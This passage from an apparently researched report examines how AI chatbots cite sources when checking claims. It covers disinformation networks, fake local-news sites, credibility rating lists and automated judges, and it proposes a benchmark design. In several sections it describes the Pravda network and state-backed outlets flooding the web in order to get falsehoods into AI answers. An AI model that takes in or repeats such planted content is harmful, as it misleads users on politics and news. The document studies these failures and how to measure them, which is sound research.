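The following month, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described an NPR test of ChatGPT on competitive US House races. ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers, about half of the total. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), one question was which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 articles the Beacon had published were about McCann, and NPR couldn't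 find out who ran the site.

ChatGPT's statements about McCann's plan may well have matched the Beacon's articles, in which case they would have scored well on groundedness. But the comparison between candidates was still skewed, because a site devoted to one of them makes that candidate's plans look more detailed. Checking sources against a list of known disinformation sites might not help either, because a new site may not be on it.

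These rates also depend on which races NPR chose. It asked about races in which the network was active, and a question about a district without such a site couldn't have produced the same error. But Huo also reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the search system can evidently make a difference even on questions that attract this kind of material.

### Flooding or missing pages

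The disinformation sites in Vykopal and colleagues' results include News Pravda, which is part of the Pravda network. This large group of sites republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in many languages. Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite these sites.

One explanation is that the Pravda network floods the web to reach AI systems. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that machines were the likely audience. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more broadly that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods that the network had spread.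 The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

The output and the links are well documented, but they don't show that the volume caused the errors. NewsGuard tested only falsehoods that the network had carried. Other sites had often carried them too, so a chatbot could have picked them up there.

The other explanation is that chatbots cite these sites when they can find little else. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a *data void*. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025 and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered. The study was small, and its lower rates partly reflect a different choice of questions.

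Later evidence also suggests that coverage matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Full Fact's repeated questions come closer to an experiment, because in several cases the main known change between a wrong answer and a right one was that a good page had been published. NPR found that most chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, so the problem may originate in search.

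NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a falsehood. Those sources may have contributed to the failures, or better sources may not have been available for those questions.

The two explanations are compatible, since flooding should work best where there are few competing pages. Flooding may not even be necessary for a narrow question, since 16 articles were enough to get the Kalamazoo Beacon cited. Separating the two effects would require comparing false claims that reliable sources cover equally poorly, some repeated on thousands of pages and others on only a few. None of these audits made that comparison.

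The answer affects what a developer should do. If volume is the main problem, removing the network's sites from search results should let better pages through. If there are no better pages, removing the sites leaves the chatbot with no evidence, and it has to say so.

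## How far credibility ratings and automated judges can be trusted

To remove unreliable sites from a chatbot's search results, or to measure how often it cites them, someone must decide which sites are unreliable. Several of the studies described so far use ratings from Media Bias Fact Check or NewsGuard for this. Most of the large studies also use a language model to compare answers with sources, because there are too many pages for a team to read. Errors in the ratings or the model's comparisons change a system's score, and may explain why studies of the same system disagree.

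### How the lists rate a publisher

Media Bias Fact Check is a small American site that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. It gives each outlet a factual reporting label and a credibility label. The factual reporting label, from "very high" to "very low", depends mainly on failed fact-checks, sourcing and transparency. The credibility label combines the factual label with the outlet's political bias and audience size, and takes off points if the outlet's home country restricts the press. Vykopal and colleagues calculate their credibility rate from the factual label, so political bias affects it less than if they had used the credibility label.

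NewsGuard's journalists judge each site against nine criteria, which add up to a score from 0 to 100. The heaviest criterion, worth 22 points, is that the site does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content. Four criteria about openness (on owners, advertising, editors and authors) are worth 25 points together. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78, while an accurate site that failed only the four openness criteria would score 75. Sites that often publish falsehoods tend to fail other criteria too, such as gathering information responsibly. But the total score alone doesn't show whether a site lost points for inaccuracy or secrecy, and inaccuracy matters far more for fact-checking.

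The listing for NewsGuard's browser extension bars research use, so researchers need a separate agreement with the company. This makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the researchers' scoring.

### Agreement between lists and the charge of bias

Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly (*PNAS Nexus*, 2023). They combined the sets into a single list of 11,520 sites. A study that only needs to separate established news organisations from hoax sites would probably get similar results from any of these lists.

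Credibility ratings can be highly correlated and still differ on which outlets count as credible. Two lists can rank outlets in the same order, but if only one treats "mostly factual" outlets as credible, a chatbot that relies on middling outlets would score very differently on each. The raters also consult many of the same published fact-checks, which partly explains their agreement.

Language models are a poor substitute for the lists. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer had nine models rate news outlets and found that the models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.79 on average) than with human experts' ratings (0.50).

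Many American conservatives believe that the raters mark down right-wing outlets for their politics. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a version of this in 2019 by asking ordinary Democrats and Republicans how much they trusted 60 outlets. When they gave both parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. The broad ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect only the fact-checkers' politics. But the outlets ranged from major newspapers to fake news sites, and a high correlation across such a wide range doesn't show whether a particular conservative outlet deserves 40 points or 65.

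That argument has reached the courts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard, whose ratings advertisers use to decide where their advertisements appear. The demand was part of an investigation into alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) links the dispute to the rating of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports that NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026 and called the investigation retaliation for protected speech. The FTC had rejected that charge when it answered NewsGuard's petition to quash the demand. NewsGuard also challenged a condition of the merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG, according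 to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION*.

The FTC later withdrew the demand, which the R Street Institute welcomed as a free speech victory in *A First Amendment Win*. A judge nevertheless denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, its attorney told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed. It argues that the FTC acted on a belief that NewsGuard rates conservative sites unfairly, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges have since asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm it had suffered.

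The case is about what the government may do to a company whose ratings it dislikes, so a win for either side would not settle whether Newsmax's rating is accurate. It does show a practical risk for researchers, because a benchmark that uses one company's ratings depends on that company's ability to withstand political and financial pressure.

### Sources without a rating

According to its extension's listing, NewsGuard covers the news sites that account for 95% of online engagement. That figure applies only to news, and the company concentrates on North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Chatbots also cite many other kinds of sources. In Seo and colleagues' CiteTrace dataset, only 9.9% of citations went to news articles, compared with 29.2% to blogs and social media, 21.1% to companies and 17.5% to official bodies.

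Most of CiteTrace's questions were not about news, so the lists should do better on fact-checks. Even so, Wikipedia was one of the two most cited sites for each of the four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested, and PubMed, a database of medical research, was in the top ten for each. Wikipedia supplied 641 of GPT-5's 12,103 sources, so treating Wikipedia differently could change GPT-5's credibility rate by about five percentage points.

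The treatment of unrated sources can matter even more. Suppose an answer cites six credible sources, one poor source and three unrated ones.

| Treatment of the three unrated sources | Credibility rate | Non-credibility rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Keep them in the total but count them as neither | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Suppose a model cites ten sources, of which six are rated credible, one is rated poor and three are unrated. Leaving out the unrated sources assumes, in effect, that they resemble the rated ones. Including them in the total lowers the credibility rate as much as if they were all poor. If someone investigated all three, the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

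Vykopal and colleagues describe both treatments in different parts of their paper, and their results depend heavily on the sources counted as neither credible nor non-credible. These made up about 27% of GPT-5's sources and 13% of Perplexity's. Among the rest, roughly 97% of GPT-5's and 99% of Perplexity's were credible. The 15-point gap between the two assistants' shares of credible sources therefore comes almost entirely from mixed or unrated sources, rather than from sites that the list marks as non-credible. Vykopal and colleagues also note a small cluster of answers with a credible groundedness of zero, which they link to unrated sources.

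### One rating for a whole site

A site's credibility rating gives little information about a particular page. A broadcaster's YouTube channel and a stranger's are on the same domain, so they would have the same rating, as would an early Reuters report and the correction that replaced it.

Jin and colleagues compared the eight qualities they scored for each page in SourceBench. Site reputation correlated with clear ownership and an accountable author, but freshness had almost no correlation with any other quality. If that is right, a well-rated site is no more likely than a poor one to supply an up-to-date page, which is a serious limitation when a rumour and its denial appear hours apart. However, their automated evaluator made its largest errors on freshness, so measurement noise may explain the weak correlations.

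### Ratings inside the chatbots

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its extension would display its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The extension costs $4.95 a month (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). It labels links after the chatbot has chosen them, so the labels may change which links a reader trusts, but they don't change the answer. The ratings can therefore still serve as an outside measure of what the chatbots cite.

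Credibility ratings are no longer an independent test if a developer also uses them to choose sources. A chatbot that cited only sites with a NewsGuard score above 60 would get a perfect credibility rate on a benchmark with the same threshold, whatever the quality of the individual pages. In June, NewsGuard launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that draws on 12,000 publishers the company has vetted and answers only from sites it rates as generally reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). Scoring this chatbot with NewsGuard's list would show only that the filter works.

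NewsGuard also grades other companies' chatbots. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11, all of which now compete to some extent with NewsGuard's own chatbot. This competition doesn't make its audits wrong, since anyone can check whether a quoted answer repeats a false claim. But a researcher who wants an independent measure should use a second list, preferably one that none of the tested systems uses for filtering.

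### How often a judge agrees with people

Seo and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o mini, more thoroughly than most. Three people labelled 200 examples for each of the judge's five tasks, and the judge's labels were compared with the majority label.

| What the judge decides | Agreement with the majority (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 89.0 | 0.86 |
| Purpose of the page | 88.5 | 0.86 |
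| Subject of the page | 83.5 | 0.82 |
| Type of publisher | 83.0 | 0.80 |
| How well the page supports the sentence | 90.5 | 0.86 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the last task, chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.86. Elsewhere in the paper, the five values have a slightly different range, 0.79 to 0.88. Both ranges are good for this kind of work. Seo and colleagues put the kappa for the automatic checker in ALCE, the 2023 citation benchmark, at 0.525.

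The suitability score depends on two labels, the page's subject and the type of publisher. The figures above imply that the judge gets both right only about 69% of the time, if its mistakes on the two are independent. Many of those mistakes won't change the score, because neighbouring categories often have the same one. But a blog about employment law would fail if the judge labelled its subject as law and pass if the judge labelled it as society and work.

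The sample was also too small to compare the judge's accuracy between models. Most of the examples for the support task came from a set with only 14 per model. If the judge scored GPT-5's writing style more harshly than Claude's, this test would probably miss it. Such a bias could change the models' ranking, whereas an error that affects every model equally lowers all the scores but keeps their order. Correcting for judge error therefore requires an error rate for each model.

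Jin and colleagues write that their judge's average error stayed within 0.5 points on every quality, but they report larger errors on relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness. The systems ranked third to twelfth in SourceBench are only 3.5 points apart out of 100, which is less than 0.2 on the five-point scale. Random errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent preference for, say, tidy government websites would not.

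Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's support decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

### What the judge never sees

Some errors occur before the judge decides anything, because of how the source text is prepared. Jin and colleagues found that summarising pages or splitting them into pieces made their evaluator clearly less accurate, so they gave it the full text. Other studies limit how much text the judge sees, from 2,500 characters for each statement in Vykopal and colleagues' method to 50,000 for each page in CiteTrace. Missing text usually makes a good citation look bad, but a missing correction can make a bad one look good.

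A judge can also miss support that isn't stated word for word. Seo and colleagues give GPT-5's "99.4%" survival figure for Covid-19 as an example of an unsupported claim. They checked the judge's verdict by searching the cited page for phrases such as "99.4%" and "did not die", and found none. But a reader could calculate the figure from the page, and a keyword search can't detect that, so the search missed this support too.

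Pages that won't load cause a further problem. Onweller and colleagues count blocked and paywalled pages as broken links, which penalises a model for citing a subscription newspaper. Seo and colleagues leave out pages they can't download. This avoids the penalty but changes the mix of sources, because they failed to download 67.9% of forum and question-and-answer pages, compared with 19.6% of news pages. They estimate that including the missing pages would raise the suitability failure rate for medicine, law and finance by seven to nine percentage points.

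The losses also differ between models. After removing unusable pages and sentences, Seo and colleagues scored 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations, 69% of GPT-5's and 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About one in six of GPT-5's citations led to a PDF, which they couldn't read. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fidelity failure rate of 33% therefore covers only a minority of its citations. The rate across all of them could in principle be anywhere from 14% to 72%, depending on how many of the unscored citations fail.

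### Why GPT-5 ranks both first and last

Three studies scored the sources of both GPT-5 and Perplexity, and two of them included GPT-4o. Perplexity's exact model varies between the studies.

| System | Vykopal and colleagues: credibility rate (%) | SourceBench: overall score (of 100) | SourceBench: site reputation (of 5) | CiteTrace: unsuitable sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 78.5 | 4.18 | 30.0 to 31.5 |
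| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 81.5 | 4.18 | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 89.1 | 4.74 | 8.0 |

SourceBench ranks the systems in the exact reverse of Vykopal and colleagues' order. The choice of which qualities to score explains much of the reversal between Perplexity and GPT-4o. The two tie on site reputation, the quality closest to a Media Bias Fact Check rating, but Perplexity falls behind overall because it scores lower on relevance and neutrality. GPT-5 leads on site reputation as well as overall, so the choice of qualities doesn't explain its position.

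The rating scheme doesn't seem to be the main reason. SourceBench does favour the kind of source GPT-5 cites, since a page gets full marks for accuracy only if it backs its claims with primary sources such as government or scientific ones. CiteTrace also rates official bodies highly. But Vykopal and colleagues also count government sites and research as credible. In CiteTrace, 59% of GPT-5's citations went to official bodies or research papers, compared with 23% for Perplexity's Sonar, so GPT-5 would probably have scored higher than Sonar there under Vykopal and colleagues' scheme too. GPT-5 must have cited a different mix of sources in their study.

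Different questions could produce a different mix of sources. Vykopal and colleagues' prompts all concern disputed claims, while CiteTrace's questions range from tax to bicycle repair. However, GPT-5 also came first on SourceBench's 20 fact-checking questions. Those questions came from an older collection of factual claims, so this result doesn't rule out that GPT-5 is weaker on recent disinformation.

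The most likely cause is how each study accessed GPT-5. Vykopal and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, where GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat and rarely used its thinking mode. Seo and colleagues used the developer interface, where it gave about five citations per question and probably reasoned every time. A system that cites 20 pages has to go further down its search results. In CiteTrace, the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22% in answers with up to five citations to 32% in those with more than 20, although that comparison mixes different models. In the 58 ChatGPT chats that used thinking mode, GPT-5's credibility rate was 85.8%, almost the same as Perplexity's.

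This evidence suggests that "GPT-5" refers to two rather different products in these studies, and that a person using the ChatGPT website in 2025 got sources closer to those Vykopal and colleagues describe. It isn't proof, because no study sent the same questions through both routes.

### 85% of statements supported, 42% of citations failing

GPT-5 also has two support scores that seem to conflict but can both be right, because one is a share of statements and the other is a share of citations. Vykopal and colleagues found that its sources supported 84.5% of its statements, while in CiteTrace 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity.

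If each statement had two links, each with an independent 58% chance of supporting it, 82% of statements would have at least one supporting link. The actual share would be lower, because the links attached to an invented statement tend to fail together. Vykopal and colleagues also check statements without a link against every source in the answer, which for GPT-5 means about 20 chances to find support. CiteTrace judges each citation separately and leaves out statements without a link.

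Pooled support is the more useful figure for readers who want to know whether the evidence for an answer exists anywhere among its sources, while the per-citation rate is closer to what they will find if they click one link to check one sentence.

The choice of scoring method affects the results even when the answers are the same. Vykopal and colleagues ran FActScore and VERIFY, the two earlier methods on which they built their own, on the same chats. The table gives the percentage of statements counted as supported under each method.

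| Assistant | FActScore | VERIFY | Vykopal and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10.4 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.4 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0 | 70.1 | 74.1 |

VERIFY and the new method rank the models in the same order, with scores three to five points apart. Vykopal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their separate label for reported claims. FActScore puts Perplexity far below both GPT models, and used alone it would suggest that Perplexity made up nearly everything. The researchers attribute FActScore's lower scores to its inclusion of questions and remarks that can't be verified, but these made up only 11% of Perplexity's units, too few to explain a drop from 86% to 10%. A technical fault in applying FActScore to Perplexity's and Qwen Chat's answers seems more likely.

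CiteTrace and the audit by Onweller and colleagues both use per-citation support, and their results agree much more closely. They have five models in common, and the table gives the percentage of each model's citations that passed in each study.

| Model | Onweller and colleagues | CiteTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5 | 66.9 |
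| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.9 | 55.2 |

Both studies rank the models in the same order, except for the two Gemini models, which score close together in each. The scores themselves differ between the studies by 16 to 28 points. Onweller and colleagues asked for long research reports and failed any fact that was absent or uncertain, while Seo and colleagues let overstatements and contradictions pass. Claude's lead in CiteTrace may have come from scoring quotations from the page instead of Claude's own sentences, but Claude also came first when Onweller and colleagues extracted sentences from the finished reports, which gives the lead some support. With only five models and perhaps 30 questions per model in the smaller study, this is modest evidence for trusting the order of these models more than any single percentage.

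## How to build a benchmark for credibility-aware grounding

The studies that disagree about GPT-5 each used their own questions, way of accessing the model, source ratings and rule for judging whether a source supports a claim. Anyone building a benchmark that scores support and credibility together has to settle these choices before running a model. Most of the parts exist, but none of the studies described so far combines them. The sizes proposed below add up to about 2,800 answers per model in each round, compared with the 2,400 that Vykopal and colleagues collected from four assistants.

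### Claims

A workable benchmark could have 600 claims, of which 200 are true, 200 are false and 200 can't be settled with the evidence available at the time. A model that calls everything false would then get only a third of the verdicts right. The established practice is to accept whatever mix the source of the claims provides. That takes less work, but the mix can be lopsided in either direction: 72% of AVeriTeC's test claims in 2025 were refuted, while about 62% of the 15,992 claims in Singh and colleagues' CommunityFact are true. With an even split, the overall score doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, but anyone who knows the real mix can get an estimate by reweighting the results for the three groups.

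Undecidable claims are the hardest to find. One untested solution is to give every question a date. Dylan (2020), in *Has Paul Pogba really retired from international football over Macron's remarks*, quotes The Sun as saying that 195sports published the Pogba story on a Sunday (25 October). The correct answer was "not enough evidence" that evening and "false" two days later, so one rumour supplies two items. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe a slower case, in which Facebook treated the claim that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory as false in April 2020 and allowed it again in May 2021, after the idea had begun to attract serious attention. The benchmark also needs old claims that nobody has ever settled. Otherwise a model could score well by answering "not enough evidence" whenever a claim is new.

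The verdicts should be balanced within each topic, language and age group, so that a model can't guess the verdict from any of them. Splitting 600 claims across five topics, four languages and three age groups would leave about ten claims per combination, or about three per verdict, which is too few to report. Each topic would have 120 claims, which gives a margin of error of about seven points around a score of 80%. With 20 claims per topic, as in Vykopal and colleagues' study, the margin is about 18 points.

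New claims have to replace old ones because models learn the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents on recent, obscure questions, which models without search answered correctly less than 2% of the time. Scores with search also dropped sharply, and the ranking of the models changed. On a benchmark with three possible verdicts, guessing alone gives 33%, so scores without search can't fall as low as 2%. Running every model once without search would still show how far its memory raises its score above 33%.

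Singh and colleagues can regenerate CommunityFact automatically from each new release of Community Notes. They left about three months between the last notes and the release they used, so that readers' ratings could settle. Waiting makes the labels more reliable but gives other sites time to publish the correct verdicts. A compromise would be to add 150 claims every quarter with provisional verdicts and rescore the models' answers if a verdict changes within three months.

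### Prompts

Each claim needs a neutral version ("Did Paul Pogba quit the France team over Macron's comments?") and a believing version that assumes the claim is true ("Why did Paul Pogba quit the France team over Macron's comments?"). Testing both is established practice. We propose also writing believing versions of the true and undecidable claims, because otherwise a model that contradicts every user would pass. Comparing the two answers for each claim shows the effect of the wording more precisely than comparing the average results for each version.

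Both versions should state the date of the question. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for search with images, does this whenever an answer may change, so that later events don't alter what counts as correct.

The prompts shouldn't require a fixed verdict such as "true" or "false", since Walters and colleagues found that this makes a model more careful than it would be in conversation. A judge then has to work out the verdict from free text, and some answers won't have a clear one. The judge should record those as "no verdict" rather than guess.

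### Live web, frozen archive or planted pages

| Evidence | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Tests the product that people use | Nobody can repeat the test exactly |
| Frozen archive | Every model searches the same pages, this year and next | Slow to build, and products with their own search can't use it |
| Planted pages | Researchers decide which sources appear | A system can't trace a rumour beyond the pages supplied |

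The proposed benchmark would combine kinds of evidence that are already in use. A frozen part with 450 claims would allow comparison over time, and a live part with the 150 newest claims would test real products. For 120 of the frozen claims, models would also answer from small sets of planted pages.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to build a frozen archive. The researchers started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 very hard search questions with known answers but no list of the pages that prove them. OpenAI's o3 searched for those pages, and 14 students marked the passages that supported each part of the answer. If something was missing, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. To add distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved up to 100 Google results for each. The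 archive has 100,195 documents for 830 questions, with an average of six evidence pages and 76 distractors per question. The labelling took more than 400 hours, or about half an hour for each question kept.

Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because at least one page for each wouldn't download. A fact-checking benchmark that did the same would lose many claims whose best evidence is in a subscription newspaper or on a forum. It would be better to save such pages by hand and drop a claim only if that fails.

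The archive also needs a fixed search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a tool that matches words and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. A difference this large could hide a real gap between two models. A tool that matches words would also favour a rumour such as Pogba's over its denial.

A collection built around the questions is also easier to search than the web. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with a separate collection of 553 million documents that was not built around those questions. Such a collection is more realistic, but it will contain unlabelled supporting pages, so raters would have to label pages after the models cite them.

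For the live part, the benchmark's organisers should save each cited page as soon as the model has answered, because the page may later change. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' work on everyday tasks against the live pages the agents had cited, then scored the same work again later. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. When three of the agents did the tasks afresh 30 days apart, their scores showed no systematic decline. Prices and availability probably change faster than news reports do, so the loss in fact-checking may be smaller.

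Live results will still vary with the search engine. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends running all systems within a short period and publishing the raw search results so others can replay them. *VistaHop* records the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. Public chatbot websites don't reveal all of this, and *TimeWarp* (2026) warns that tests that block automated visitors will probably get stricter. Asking each live question three times would at least show how much the answers vary.

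After each live round, the saved pages can go into the archive with their capture times. One year's live claims then become frozen claims the next year, and researchers can run the same claim in both the live and frozen settings to see how much of a failure is due to search.

### Keeping the verdict out of the evidence

A published fact-check or knowledge from after the question date can give a model the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) counts evidence as leaked if it relies on someone's verification of the same claim or reveals something that wasn't yet known when the claim was made. A later page isn't automatically a leak, since it may report the original event without drawing on any fact-check.

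This definition would exclude Pogba's denial, because he posted it after the rumour appeared. Setting the cutoff at the date of the question instead of the date of the claim solves the problem. A person asking on 27 October could have read the denial, so the model should be able to read it too.

Blocking fact-checking sites is established practice. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removed results from more than 150 of them. But Dylan's fact-check of the Pogba story is on the Free Press Journal's website, and the Journal is an ordinary newspaper, so a domain list would either miss the fact-check or block the whole newspaper. Blocking by keyword can remove too much. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk", and was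 left with no evidence for 667 claims. Adding "fake news" to the list would have removed Pogba's own statement. People should therefore review the pages that a filter flags, at least in the frozen part.

Search-engine date filters are also common, but they often let later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on about 390 forecasting questions and limited the results to pages from before each question opened. On Google, at least one page contained important later information for 71% of questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

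They found four causes:

- *Updated pages.* A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- *Links to newer stories.* A 2016 article had a related item about a launch in December 2023.
- *Wrong dates.* A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- *Silence.* A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

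Saved copies avoid most of these problems if someone saved them in time. Lu and Setiawan tried to date the evidence in AVeriTeC retrospectively. About 40% of it had a usable publication date, another 40% had only the date on which an archive had copied the page, and the rest had neither. A copy made before the cutoff proves that the page existed by then, but a later copy doesn't show when the page first appeared. After they removed all evidence that they couldn't date to before the claim, 54% of the claims in one part of the data had none left. Saving pages while a claim is new therefore takes much less work than trying to date them later.

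No filter catches every leak. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filters and found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 20 such results would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak. The organisers should therefore search the logs for leaks after each run. Wang and colleagues, who studied leaked exam answers, look for suspicious web addresses, measure the longest passage that a page shares with the question, and have a language model decide whether the page gives the answer. On one hand-labelled set, the language model found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

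In the live part, the organisers should allow fact-check pages and report scores separately for answers that cite a fact-check and answers that don't. A good fact-check is useful evidence for a real user, and blocking these pages isn't always possible. *ClaimCheck* notes, for example, that OpenAI's search tool couldn't be held to a cutoff date. In the frozen part, the organisers should keep about half of the claims private, as FACTS Grounding does.

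### The same claim with different sources

The planted pages are meant to show why a model reached its verdict. Each of the 120 claims appears in four versions that differ only in their sources. The table uses the Pogba claim, and the good source is BBC's *Paul Pogba*, which reports his denial.

| Condition | Pages supplied | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Good source present | The BBC's report and Mehr's | The model can't resolve a simple conflict |
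| Good source absent | Mehr's report and the one from 195sports | It won't admit that the evidence is weak |
| Good source outnumbered | The BBC's report and six that repeat the rumour | It counts pages |
| Names swapped | The BBC's text under Mehr's name, and Mehr's under the BBC's | It relies too much on the name, or ignores it |

Each set should also contain enough neutral pages about Pogba to bring the total to eight, in random order, so that neither the set's length nor a page's position explains the result. Experiments have already varied the number of repetitions and the publisher's name separately, but applying all four conditions to the same real claims is new.

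Su and colleagues disagree with CONFACT about whether credibility should affect a verdict, so the right answer when names are swapped isn't obvious. It should depend on what the pages contain. The BBC's text quotes Pogba's post at length, and a reader can check a direct quotation whoever publishes it. Swapping the names should change the verdict, or at least the confidence, only if neither text contains anything checkable. Raters who haven't seen the original pages should therefore decide what each altered set supports, and their decision becomes the reference verdict for that set.

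The more reputable source should be wrong in 40 of the 120 claims. A model that always follows the more reputable source would then be right on only 67% of the claims when both sources are present. This does happen in practice. For example, an outdated article on PayPal's website still named the previous chief executive. But reputable sources are wrong much less often than in this benchmark, so the organisers should report these 40 claims separately. Training a model on this mixture could teach it to distrust good newspapers.

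Natural conflicts between sources are scarce. People confirmed a conflict for only about 9% of the claims that Ge and colleagues started with. At that rate, finding 120 conflicts would mean screening about 1,300 claims, before checking whether the conflicting sources differ in credibility. Planting altered pages avoids most of this work, but it also attributes made-up text to real publishers, so the pages must stay on a closed system.

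Models may also remember whether a famous claim is true. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) avoids this by inventing a world with its own facts. An invented publisher has no reputation, though, so a test of credibility would have to use real names or supply a description of each publisher. Recent, little-known claims are a better compromise for most of the benchmark.

### Rating pages instead of publishers

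The usual approach is to look up each publisher on a rating list, which takes seconds. Rating single pages is slower, but it allows for an outdated article on a good site or a football club's statement about its own player. Seo and colleagues moved partway towards this by scoring types of source by subject. The proposal is to have three people with some knowledge of the subject rate each page, using a short checklist:

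1. Does the publisher have first-hand knowledge, or is it repeating someone else?
2. What is its record on this subject, according to at least two rating lists where they have entries?
3. Is the page current at the date of the question, and has anyone corrected it?
4. Overall, is the page's credibility on this subject high, medium, low or unknown?

The raters shouldn't know the reference verdict. If they did, they would tend to rate pages that agree with it as credible, and the credibility score would repeat the verdict score. They need to see the publisher's record, because CONFACT's annotators, who had to judge for themselves, accepted many sources that experts had flagged.

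"Unknown" should remain a separate value, because both usual ways of treating unrated sources distort the credibility rate. The organisers can instead publish a range, with the lowest rate counting every unknown page as poor and the highest counting every one as good. They should also publish each page's three ratings separately, since a page that raters disagree on is different from one they all rate medium.

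With about six evidence pages per claim, the frozen part would need around 8,000 ratings. At five minutes each, that is nearly 700 hours of work, more than BrowseComp-Plus took. Rating only the pages that at least one model cites would reduce the work, but new pages would then need rating each time a new model was tested.

### Using a source and mentioning it

An answer *uses* a source when it relies on the page to show that something is true, and *mentions* a source when it links to the page to show what someone published. Linking to a propaganda site to show where a false story began is a mention, and it is good fact-checking. Philosophers make a similar distinction between using a word to refer to something and mentioning the word itself, as in "'Paris' has five letters."

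A simple way to tell whether an answer uses a source or only mentions it is to suppose that the cited page is wrong. The citation is a use if the answer's conclusion would lose support, and a mention if it would not. The wording alone isn't enough to tell, because "195sports reported that he had retired" can introduce a correction or serve as proof.

For both kinds of citation, the benchmark needs to check that the source supports what the answer attributes to it. An answer that attributes a story to the wrong outlet makes a factual error, as Meta AI did with *Le Point*. The publisher's credibility matters only when the answer uses the source as evidence, rather than just reporting what it said. Vykopal and colleagues instead exclude reported claims, which is simpler but leaves false attributions unscored. This way of labelling citations by role is a proposal, and the organisers would first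 have to test how often two people agree on the labels.

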